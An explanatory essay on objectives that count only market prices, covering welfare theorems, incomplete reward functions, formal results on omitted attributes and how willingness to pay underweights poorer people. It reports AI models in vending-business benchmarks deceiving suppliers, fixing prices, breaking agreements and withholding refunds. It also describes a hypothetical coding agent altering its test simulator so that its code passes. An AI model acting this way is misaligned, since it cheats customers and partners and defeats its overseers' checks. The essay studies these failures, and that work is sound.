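# Specifying objectives for optimisers so that they count welfare markets do not price

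## What prices measure and what they leave out

An optimiser is any system, whether software or an institution, that searches for the action that scores highest on an objective, the function someone has told it to maximise. A route-planning program that looks for the cheapest way to deliver parcels is an optimiser, and so is a company whose managers choose the plan they expect to be most profitable. Objectives like these are often stated in money, because money puts steel, haircuts and software on one scale and because the accounts already exist. But the people who set them seldom want money for its own sake. They want people to live well, though what that means is disputed, and they use profit, output or cost savings as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want.

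People care about many features of the world, or attributes, such as income, clean air, health and time with their families. Market prices are an imperfect proxy for welfare because they track some attributes closely, some loosely and some not at all. Non-market welfare is the part of welfare that prices do not record, and an objective written purely in prices has no term for it.

### How a price forms

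CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 8 Supply and demand* analyses the market for bread in one city, where many bakeries sell identical loaves to many buyers. Each buyer has a willingness to pay, the maximum amount they would pay for one unit of a good. Ranking buyers from the highest willingness to pay to the lowest gives a falling demand curve. The first buyer would pay up to about €4.75 for a loaf, the 5,000th €2 and the 10,000th only 50 cents. The bakeries' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more loaf, rises from about €1 for the cheapest loaf to €2 for the 5,000th.

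The two curves cross at 5,000 loaves and a price of €2. If bakeries charged more, some loaves would go unsold and a bakery would cut its price. If they charged less, bread would run out and some buyers would offer more.

Most buyers get their loaf for less than they would have paid. Someone willing to pay €3.25 comes away €1.25 ahead, and consumer surplus is the sum of these gains over all buyers. If f(q) is the willingness to pay of the buyer at place q in the line, P the price and Q the number of loaves sold, then

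consumer surplus = ∫₀^Q (f(q) − P) dq,

which is the area between the demand curve and the price. Bakeries gain too: the 1,000th loaf costs €1.11 to make and sells for €2. Add the gains on both sides and the total grows with every extra loaf for as long as the next buyer's willingness to pay exceeds the next loaf's cost. It peaks at the 5,000th loaf, where the two are equal. One loaf more would cost more to bake than any remaining buyer would give for it.

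The price of a loaf equals what the last buyer is willing to pay and what the last loaf costs to produce. It gives little information about what the other 4,999 loaves are worth to the people who eat them.

Prices leave out some effects entirely. An externality is a cost or benefit to others that a person does not take into account when acting. Suppose the bakeries make noise and smoke. They pay for flour and wages but not for the neighbours' lost sleep, so they bake more bread than they would if they had to bear that cost too. A related problem arises with public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily exclude anyone. A household behind a flood barrier stays dry whether or not it has paid, so each household has a reason to let the others pay, and a private seller would collect far less than the barrier is worth to all of them together.

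### The first welfare theorem

The best-known formal result in favour of market outcomes is the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved in the 1950s. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the theorem shows that if markets are complete and perfectly competitive, voluntary trade leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no reallocation could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Markets are complete when people can make every possible trade, including trades in future goods and in effects on third parties. Perfect competition here means that there are no transaction costs, no market power and no private information.

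The proof is short and shows where the limits of the result lie. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) gives the classical version in modern notation. It considers an alternative allocation in which everyone does at least as well as in the market outcome and one person does better. At market prices, that person's new bundle of goods must cost more than the old one, since otherwise they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because people who could reach the same welfare for less money would have spent the difference on something they wanted. The alternative therefore costs more in total than the market outcome. But firms are already maximising profit at these prices, so no feasible production plan is worth more in total, and the alternative cannot exist.

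Each step from prices to welfare relies on an assumption. The calculation leaves out effects that have no price and goods that nobody can buy. For a single market such as bread, CORE Econ lists four conditions: many buyers and sellers of identical goods, participants who all take the price as given, no external effects, and a complete contract between each buyer and seller. Most real markets fail to meet at least one. Firms sell goods that differ from their rivals', carbon emissions are an external effect, and the buyer of a second-hand car may not know whether it runs.

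Even where every condition holds, the theorem does not address whether everyone has enough. The proof takes each person's budget as given, whatever its size. It treats a rich person's last luxury and a poor person's only meal the same way, as items in a bundle with a cost. Standard theory excludes starvation by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. Coles and Hammond's *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* drops that assumption and models a population of farmers with the same tastes and techniques, who differ only in how much land they own. There is enough land and labour to feed everybody. But land is scarce relative to labour, so if all the farmers lived, there would be more workers than the land could employ, the wage would fall to zero, and those without land could not buy food. In equilibrium, the wage is instead just enough to feed a full-time worker, and some of the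 landless find no work and starve. Coles and Hammond prove that this outcome is still Pareto efficient, and so not a market failure in the economist's sense, because feeding the unemployed would mean taking something from somebody else.

A companion result, the second welfare theorem, also separates efficiency from distribution. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, a society can reach any final distribution it chooses through perfect markets, provided it first hands out the right starting endowments. The choice of distribution has to come from outside the market.

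### The case for using prices

Prices can still be a reasonable target despite this. The alternative is for someone to write down what everything is worth, and *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the classic reason to doubt that anyone can. The facts needed for a good decision are scattered among many people, who know of such things as an idle machine, a half-empty ship or a surplus in one warehouse. Much of this knowledge cannot go into statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. A planner also cannot look up what people want, because resources have to serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

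In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a new use for it appears or a mine shuts. Users of tin economise, makers of substitutes expand, and the users of those substitutes adjust in turn. Almost none of them know which of the two events raised the price, and they do not need to. A designer who replaced prices with a hand-written list of social values would have to gather the information that prices carry by other means, and keep updating it as conditions changed.

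Another argument for using willingness to pay is that it respects people's choices, because it comes from what they do with their own money, not from an official's or a programmer's idea of what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) traces a long tradition of thought in which the freedom to exchange what one owns does not need to be justified by its results. According to the same entry, the strict mathematical conditions of the first welfare theorem "never hold in practice", but the argument about coordination still applies to real markets.

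Both arguments have force, but they apply less widely than they may seem to. Hayek's reasoning applies to things that people buy and sell, and to people who can buy them. Someone who badly needs tin but has no money does not affect its price. The argument from liberty has a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that strict property rights can leave some people to starve, and a defender must then either accept that result or admit that consequences matter. It adds that Hayek did not think markets reward moral desert. It is therefore reasonable for an optimiser to use prices for what they record well, but its designer needs to know what they leave out.

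### Three gaps

Some things people value are traded only in part or not at all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention fair treatment and caring for one's own children as things that people cannot fully trade. A parent can hire a nanny, whose wage appears in the accounts, but no payment records what the evening at home was worth to parent or child. If an optimiser that schedules shifts to minimise labour costs saves money by moving the parent to nights, its objective will include the saving but not the lost evenings. Care is an omitted attribute here, meaning that people value it but the objective leaves it out. Formal work on incomplete objectives shows that optimisation can reduce such attributes rather than just leave them unchanged.

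Willingness to pay depends on both how much people want something and how much money they have. The landless farmers in Coles and Hammond's model want food as much as anyone could, but their willingness to pay for it is close to zero because they have nothing to pay with. An optimiser that maximises total willingness to pay would give the food to whoever bids more, even a landowner who has already eaten.

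*Essentials are priced at the value of the last unit.* If a city buys 5,000 loaves of bread at €2 each, its bread supply is worth €10,000 at market prices. But €2 is only what the last loaf is worth to its buyer. Nearly every buyer would have paid more, and some more than twice as much, so €10,000 understates the value of the whole supply. The error is slight when a plan changes the supply a little, but large when it puts the whole supply at risk, and larger still when people have nothing else to eat. This would happen even if everyone had the same income, because a price reflects marginal value, the value of one more unit, and the first units of food or water do far more for a person than the last.

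### Where price-based objectives enter AI

An AI agent told to make money is the plainest case. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a benchmark from the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers and refund demands. The headline score is the money in the account at year's end, averaged over five runs. In a version with competing machines, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it fabricated supplier bids in the process, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price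 to its competitors and soon undercut it.

The result shows that the objective counts the higher balance from an unpaid refund but not the cheated customer's loss. It does not prove that the objective forces misconduct, because this was a simulation and a model can make money honestly.

Prices can also enter an objective less visibly, through training data. Suppose a health insurer wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it most, and trains a model to predict each patient's future costs. Cost is easy to measure and rises with illness. But a sick person who could not afford treatment, or could not get to a clinic, has cost the insurer little, so the model will learn to rate people like them as healthy.

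Evaluations are a third route. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe an OpenAI benchmark that tests AI models on professional work, with contents they chose by economic weight. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks were digital. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. Each task also has a dollar value, which is the time it takes an expert multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage.

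GDPval is a measure of capability, not a training objective. Prices determine which tasks it includes but not which work is judged better, since professionals from the same occupation compare the work of humans and models without being told which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the first version leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on communication between people. Unpaid care could not have entered at any stage of the selection because it earns no wages. The selection is sensible for a benchmark of economically valuable work, but it would matter more if a developer trained a model to score higher and treated the score as a measure of how much good the model does.

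### When software chooses for people

The first welfare theorem assumes that the person who chooses is the person whose welfare is at stake. Perrier restates the theorem for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can act with a good deal of independence across most kinds of work. In his version, market outcomes remain efficient if prices, rights or institutions cover several further matters, including delegation and influence over what people want. If all AI systems are mere tools and the other conditions hold, his version reduces to the original theorem.

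Take delegation. A household uses a shopping agent that has learned the household's tastes from noisy feedback. The agent maximises its own objective U, while the household's welfare is W, and the gap between them is D = U − W. Let b be the basket within the budget that is best for the household and a the basket the agent picks. Since the agent prefers a, U(a) is at least as large as U(b). Substituting W + D for U and rearranging gives

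W(b) − W(a) ≤ D(a) − D(b) ≤ 2 × the largest absolute value of D over the affordable baskets.

If the agent misjudges every basket by at most €5, the household loses at most €10. The bound is reassuring only when the error is small everywhere the agent might search, and an objective that omits an attribute can be far off for the very baskets it scores highest. The bound also assumes that U and W share a common scale, which is a strong assumption about welfare.

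The other addition is what Perrier calls an autonomy externality. A firm may sell a cheap AI service while also running technology that shapes its users' attention and preferences. Users may be worse off despite the low price, because satisfying a desire that someone else planted in them is not the same as satisfying one they formed themselves. As with factory smoke, the price leaves out the harm, but this harm works through people's beliefs and wants, which makes their willingness to pay weaker evidence of what is good for them.

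Perrier notes that when these conditions fail, the theorem no longer guarantees that the market outcome is efficient, though it may still be. He grants that delegation, manipulation and unverifiable quality are familiar market failures, but argues that AI changes their scale. The paper is theoretical and does not measure that scale.

### Whether a market has an objective

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come close to describing a market as a huge optimiser with a faulty objective. On their account, perfect markets maximise a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's welfare into one score. Each person's weight in that score depends on what they owned at the start, so someone who began with little has a low weight.

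The opposing view is that a market has no objective for a designer to correct, because it consists of people trading for their own reasons. Bad outcomes then come from how their choices interact, as when each household waits for the others to pay for a flood barrier. Hayek's account of the tin market fits this view, since nobody in it sees the whole market or gives orders.

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what it describes. An economist can work out afterwards a set of weights for which the market outcome maximises the weighted total, but nobody chose those weights and nobody in the market was trying to maximise that total. The disagreement matters to a reformer because one side will look for a goal to rewrite and the other for rules, property rights and taxes to change. It matters less to someone building an optimiser, because a firm's pricing software or purchasing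 agent does have a stated objective. A designer who writes market value into that objective has chosen the market's weights, whichever side is right about the market itself.

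## What happens to values missing from the objective

An optimiser has a reason to let an attribute deteriorate when its objective omits that attribute and protecting it uses resources that could serve the objective. Suppose a factory's objective includes output but not the cleanliness of the river beside it. An optimiser running the factory gains nothing from dirty water as such, but keeping the river clean takes money, equipment and staff time that could go towards raising output. How far the optimiser will let the river deteriorate, and whether people end up worse off overall, depends on conditions that researchers have worked out mathematically.

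### Why objectives are incomplete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a designer can rarely avoid the problem by including every value in the objective, and they support this by comparison with contracts. When one person hires another, the ideal agreement would be a complete contingent contract, which fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can hardly ever write one. Even a contract that looks complete, such as a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

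The counterpart in AI is the reward function, which scores a system's behaviour during training, and it has gaps for much the same reasons. Designers cannot think of every situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system with the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle a group of point-earning targets without finishing the race. Covering unlikely cases also takes effort that may not seem worthwhile. Some goals are useless in a reward function because no known training method can turn them into a score, much as some contract terms are useless because no court could check them. Designers may also leave gaps deliberately, starting with a rough reward and revising it when they learn more, just as people may sign a rough contract and renegotiate it later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

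The comparison with contracts breaks down in two places. First, courts and custom supply many of a contract's missing terms. A seller who delivers rotten peas cannot expect full payment just because the contract did not mention rot. A reward function has no such support unless someone builds it. Second, a human worker has interests of their own, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. The system and the designer can still conflict, even though the goal came from the designer, because the system gets the goal as stated. Wherever that differs from what the designer values, the system can do better on the stated goal at the designer's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that this conflict arises in ordinary present-day systems as well as in hypothetical superintelligent ones.

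### A model of an incomplete objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising an incomplete objective does more harm than good. Their model describes the world by L attributes that people care about, s₁ to s_L. Utility U(s) measures how good a state of the world is for people, and it rises with every attribute. Each attribute uses resources, and total use R(s) cannot exceed a fixed amount. Each attribute also has a minimum value, given by b₁ to b_L.

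The designer gives the optimiser an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of them. The optimiser then gradually changes the world, within the resource limit, until the objective is as high as possible. The model makes no assumption about how the optimiser searches.

Theorem 1 states that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. To see why, suppose the optimiser has settled with one omitted attribute above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly frees some resources, because every attribute uses them. Spending those resources on an attribute in the objective gives a state that is within the limit and scores higher, so the optimiser had not reached the maximum.

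This proof does not use people's utility, so an attribute they would give almost anything to keep falls to its minimum just as surely as one they barely notice.

The theorem does not show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this state "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose two attributes, A and D, cannot be negative or add up to more than 10. If utility is 10A + D, the best possible state is A = 10 and D = 0, and an optimiser that maximises only A will reach it.

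Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the result must be bad. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of states that are within the resource limit and at least as good as u must be compact. In particular, the set cannot stretch to infinity in any direction, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete objective can drive utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

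The proof extends the earlier argument. By compactness, one of the acceptable states (those with utility of at least u) scores highest on the objective. From that state, the optimiser can still lower an omitted attribute slightly and raise a mentioned one, as long as the omitted attribute is above its floor. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so it cannot be acceptable. An optimiser that maximises the objective therefore ends in a state with utility below u.

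Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the condition fails, some incomplete objective has a path to its maximum along which utility keeps returning to u or higher.

### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only A and B in the objective. In a simplified version, utility is A + B + C + D, no attribute can fall below zero, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space.

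Suppose the system starts with revenue A = 1, engagement B = 1, diversity C = 7 and well-being D = 7. The optimiser maximises A + B, raising A and B by equal amounts while C and D fall by equal amounts. The last column of the table shows what happens if utility includes ln D instead of D.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Objective (A + B) | Utility (A + B + C + D) | Utility with ln D in place of D |
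|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 16.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| 7.07 | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.16 | 9.5 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | falls without limit |

At first the optimiser does a lot of good. Resource use grows with the square of each attribute, so the seventh unit of diversity takes up far more attention than the second unit of revenue, and giving up a little diversity yields about seven times as much revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and utility reaches 20, the highest value the limit allows. After that, the trade gets steadily worse. At (7, 7, 1, 1) giving up a little diversity yields only a seventh as much revenue, and utility is back to 16. The final step raises the objective by about 1%, from 14 to 14.14, and eliminates all the remaining diversity and well-being.

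In this version, utility stops falling at 14.14 because D cannot go below zero, where it simply adds nothing to utility. Using ln D instead represents something people cannot do without. Each halving of D then lowers utility by about 0.69, however little is left. Once C and D are down to 0.01, the objective can rise by less than 0.00002 more, but an optimiser that pursues this last gain will lower utility without limit. Utility is 0.3 when C and D are one millionth and −6.6 when they are one billionth. Theorem 2 describes this case, since ln D has no lower bound.

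In the original example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the objective, and utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever pair they used.

### When the argument applies

The loss depends on strong optimisation. Up to (5, 5, 5, 5), an optimiser that raises A + B serves people well, and a designer who stops it there gets the best state possible. Beyond that point, the objective keeps rising while utility starts to fall, so the designer can't tell from the score when to stop. A better search method can therefore make a useful objective harmful, even if nobody changes the objective.

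The mentioned and omitted attributes must also compete for the same resources. If a charity paid for community well-being out of a separate fund, the recommender system could not convert that money into advertising revenue. Some attributes support each other. A factory that ruins its workers' health will lose output, so a profit-maximising optimiser has a reason to protect health, but only up to the point where further protection would reduce profit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules out such cases by assuming that increasing any attribute always uses up resources. The harm an incomplete objective does in practice therefore depends partly on how often the attributes it omits support the ones it counts.

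The third requirement is that extra units of an attribute become less valuable or more costly. In the example with utility 10A + D, another unit of A was always worth ten units of D, so it was right to run D down to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine value and cost in one ratio, which they call sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂R/∂sᵢ),

or the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. They prove that the condition in Theorem 2 holds if the sensitivity of every attribute never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, provided that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and that no attribute ever becomes almost free to increase. Falling value is normal for most goods, as the demand curve for bread showed. The assumption of separate terms is more restrictive, because it means that the value of clean air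 cannot depend on how healthy people are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies, including holding the omitted attributes fixed and revising the objective as the world changes.

### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more recent result that does not rely on a list of attributes. In its setting, a designer fixes an objective before the AI agent learns about its environment. The objective is consequentialist, here meaning that it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its objective counts power outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator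 so that the code still passes. The designer could add a rule against either trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks for anyone to list beforehand.

One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or people's wishes, which is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary objective, which can do far more damage because it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of the outcomes these two agents produce.

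Their main theorem gives the least amount of information about people's wishes that an objective must contain for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(V, v).

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the chance that a capable agent aiming at that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. V is the safety threshold, and v is the average value that results from maximising an arbitrary objective, plus half the standard deviation of that value. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability V is from one that lands heads with probability v. Roughly, the designer has to supply enough information to pick out a safe outcome, and has to do so many times over, because most of the outcomes on the list will be unattainable.

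The theorem assumes a fixed objective and a very capable agent. It also assumes that the value of one outcome is independent of the value of any other, and that what people want is independent of what is attainable. The bound is large only if each particular outcome is very unlikely to be attainable.

For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. That estimate may be too pessimistic even on their own assumptions. The KL term measures how much information it takes to find some safe outcome, which can be far less than it takes to describe one in full. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is much smaller than training datasets. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily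 rare or attainability is far lower than one in a million.

The assumption that outcomes reveal nothing about each other is also unrealistic, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that a similar one would be too. They extend the theorem to clusters of equally valuable outcomes, and argue that the bound could remain large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave richer kinds of generalisation to future work. They also leave open whether the theorem applies to AI systems after training, since such systems do not explicitly maximise an objective while in use.

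Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even an objective containing very little information can lead to better results than an uninformed agent would achieve, if the designer limits the agent's capability by the right amount. This is consistent with what the four-attribute example shows about moderate optimisation.

### Models told to maximise a bank balance

Marklund and colleagues note that most published cases of AI systems exploiting flawed objectives have been benign. Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business, shows how current models behave when their objective is to make money. A refund is a simple case of a shared resource, because each dollar returned to a customer leaves the account.

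Andon Labs runs the test in two forms. In the solo version, a model starts with $500 and has no rivals. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other, so a model's balance depends on its rivals as well as its own decisions. Claude Opus 5's average of $11,182 is a solo score, although TechRepublic attributed it to the competitive runs.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017 in the solo version of Vending-Bench, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude was told simply to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model listed refund avoidance among its strategies and won a 40% price cut from a supplier by falsely claiming to be loyal. Andon Labs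 found similar conduct in two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the conduct across the three models included forming price cartels, lying about having paid refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

The Arena runs in July 2026 put Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a third model, Kimi K3. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a drink, according to Inc. Russia, and went a cent below it as soon as the others agreed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six runs, and it offered competitors wholesale discounts if they followed its retail prices.

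Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three newer models did not collude in September, but all three deceived suppliers. The table gives the average balances and reported conduct of six models. Arena scores are comparable only within the same month, because the competitors changed.

| Model | Solo balance | Arena balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
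| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 (September) | kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 (July) | invented rival supplier offers, ignored valid refund requests, broke 11 agreements |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 (September) | hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 (July) | proposed a minimum price and undercut it, broke two agreements |
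| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 (September) | made up price histories, misstated agreed terms |
| Kimi K3 | not reported here | about $3,200 (July) | broke one agreement |

These results do not show that misconduct raises earnings. In July, according to TechFeed, Sol finished slightly ahead of Opus 5 despite breaking far fewer agreements and paying far more refunds. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and was the only model to initiate price-fixing in five Arena runs. It still finished behind Opus 4.8 and behind GPT-5.5, which never agreed to collude. In the solo version, it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

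Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Andon Labs found no deception in its runs, though the model still sometimes fixed prices, and in one case raised them by about 34% after reaching an agreement. Its losses had little to do with honesty. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, paid suppliers about twice as much, and often left its machine mostly empty.

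Opus 4.8's mistakes also help explain why the scores do not track misconduct more closely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern an optimiser that has pushed its objective as far as resources allow, so that any further gain has to come from reducing something the objective omits. A business with an empty machine is far from that point, because it can earn more by restocking, which also benefits its customers. Differences in basic competence between current models can therefore easily outweigh whatever they gain by withholding refunds.

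Other influences on behaviour are hard to separate from the objective. The models often identified their setting as a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were not real. Training matters too, since models with the same instruction behaved very differently. Opus 5's conduct also contrasts with its results in Anthropic's own tests, where TechFeed reports that it had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. The scores are noisy as well. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, Opus 5's solo average has a margin of $2,094 either way, which is more than its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. A more direct test of the objective would run the same model twice under the same conditions and subtract unpaid refunds from its score only in the second run.

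## Why objectives based on willingness to pay neglect people with little money

An objective that values goods by willingness to pay can cover every good people care about and still serve people with little money badly, because what people can offer depends on how much money they have. For example, subtracting unpaid refunds from a vending machine's score would protect customers who had paid for a drink but do nothing for a thirsty person who could not afford one.

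### How a competitive market weights people

As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noted, perfect markets give more weight to the welfare of people who start with more. The mathematics behind this goes back to Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, who wanted to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply meets demand in every market. He looked for it among the allocations that maximise

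W = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is the utility of person i and αᵢ is that person's weight.

Imagine a planner who maximises W with the resources available. At the maximum, one more unit of bread must add the same amount to W whichever bread-eater gets it, since otherwise the planner would move bread from one to another. That common amount acts as the price of bread, and for each person it equals αᵢ times their marginal utility from bread. Now let the same person go shopping at these prices with a fixed budget. They buy bread until its marginal utility equals its price times δᵢ, where δᵢ is their marginal utility of income, or what one more unit of money is worth to them. The planner and the shopper choose the same bundle if

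αᵢ = 1/δᵢ.

The remaining step is to find weights at which each person's bundle costs exactly their budget. Negishi's procedure starts from any set of weights, computes the planner's best allocation and its prices, and compares each person's budget with the cost of their bundle. It then raises the weight of anyone with money left over and lowers the weight of anyone who has overspent. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights needs no adjustment, and at those weights the planner's allocation is a market equilibrium.

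Richer people get higher weights because they can afford larger bundles, and the planner gives a large bundle only to someone with a high weight. Suppose two people have 101,000 to spend between them, and each has utility ln(spending). With equal weights, the planner would give each person 50,500. To leave one with 1,000 and the other with 100,000, the planner must give the richer person 100 times the weight of the poorer one.

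Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi's theorem comments that the desires of those with the least need for goods and services get the greatest weight. This is true of the need for money in general, though a rich person can still badly need a particular medicine. The weights also depend on more than wealth. Someone who spends half their income on carers and a wheelchair probably gains more from an extra euro than a healthy neighbour with the same income, and so has a lower weight.

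Under these weights, an extra euro adds the same amount to W whoever receives it, because αᵢ × δᵢ = 1 for everyone. Adding up willingness to pay therefore gives less weight to the people whose welfare a euro raises most, though it can look neutral because it treats every euro alike.

The theorem shows that markets favour the rich only if everyone's utility is measured on a common scale. Without one, an economist could double the numbers used for one person's utility, which would halve that person's weight and leave the allocation unchanged. Some economists deny that a common scale is possible, but anyone who denies it also gives up the claim that total willingness to pay measures total welfare.

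### Two patients and one dose

Suppose a hospital's software has one dose of a medicine left and gives it to whichever of two patients would pay more. Each patient's utility is ln(income left), plus v if they get the medicine, so v measures how much they need it. The most a patient with income Y would pay is the price p that leaves them no better or worse off than going without:

ln(Y − p) + v = ln Y, which gives p = Y(1 − e^−v).

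The first patient has an income of 1,000 and a need of v = 2, and would pay at most 865. The second has an income of 100,000 and a need of v = 0.05, and would pay at most 4,877. The software gives the dose to the second patient, whose need is one-fortieth of the first patient's.

When v is small, the bid is roughly Y × v. Marginal utility of income is 1/Y with this utility function, so the patient's Negishi weight is Y, and the bid is roughly need times weight. When v is large, the bid levels off because nobody can offer more than they have. Even if the first patient would die without the medicine, their bid could not exceed 1,000, and anyone with an income above about 20,500 could outbid them for a benefit of 0.05.

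The result also depends on who owns the dose at the start. If the first patient owned it, the least money they would take to go without it, called their willingness to accept, would be 1,000(e² − 1), or 6,389. The second patient would offer no more than 4,877, so the first would keep the dose. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, and a designer who asks only what people would pay assumes that neither patient owns the dose.

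An economist could object that the problem is the distribution of income, and that the remedy is to transfer money and keep the bidding rule. In this example, transferring 4,400 from the second patient to the first would be enough to reverse the bids. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity ...*, accepts this in principle but says the necessary compensation "is practically never paid". He examines which way of sharing out a scarce good works better when incomes stay as they are.

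### Prices against equal rations

Weitzman compares a market price with a rule that gives everyone the same amount. In his model, a household facing price p buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

units of the good. Here ε stands for need, which he measures by how much more or less a household buys than others with the same income. λ is the marginal utility of money, which is higher for poorer households, and A and B are constants. Weitzman sets the average ε to 0 and the average λ to 1, and assumes that need and income are unrelated. The ideal is to give each household the average amount plus its ε, which is what it would buy if all incomes were equal. He judges each system by its average squared distance from that ideal, and finds that

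advantage of prices over rations = V(ε) − B²p²V(λ),

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. The first term is the error from equal rations, which ignore differences in need. The second is the error from prices, which respond to differences in money as well.

The table shows the formula applied to four households sharing 40 units of water, with A = 15, B = 5 and p = 1. The value of ε is 2 for high need and −2 for low need. Under mild inequality, λ is 0.8 for the richer households and 1.2 for the poorer ones; under wide inequality, it is 0.2 and 1.8.

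| Household | Ideal | Equal ration | Price, mild inequality | Price, wide inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, high need | 12 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Richer, low need | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Poorer, high need | 12 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Poorer, low need | 8 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

Selling water at a market-clearing price comes closer to the ideal than equal rations when inequality is mild. When inequality is wide, equal rations do much better, because under pricing a richer household that needs little water buys more than a poorer one that needs a lot. A higher market-clearing price has the same effect as wider inequality because it makes income matter more.

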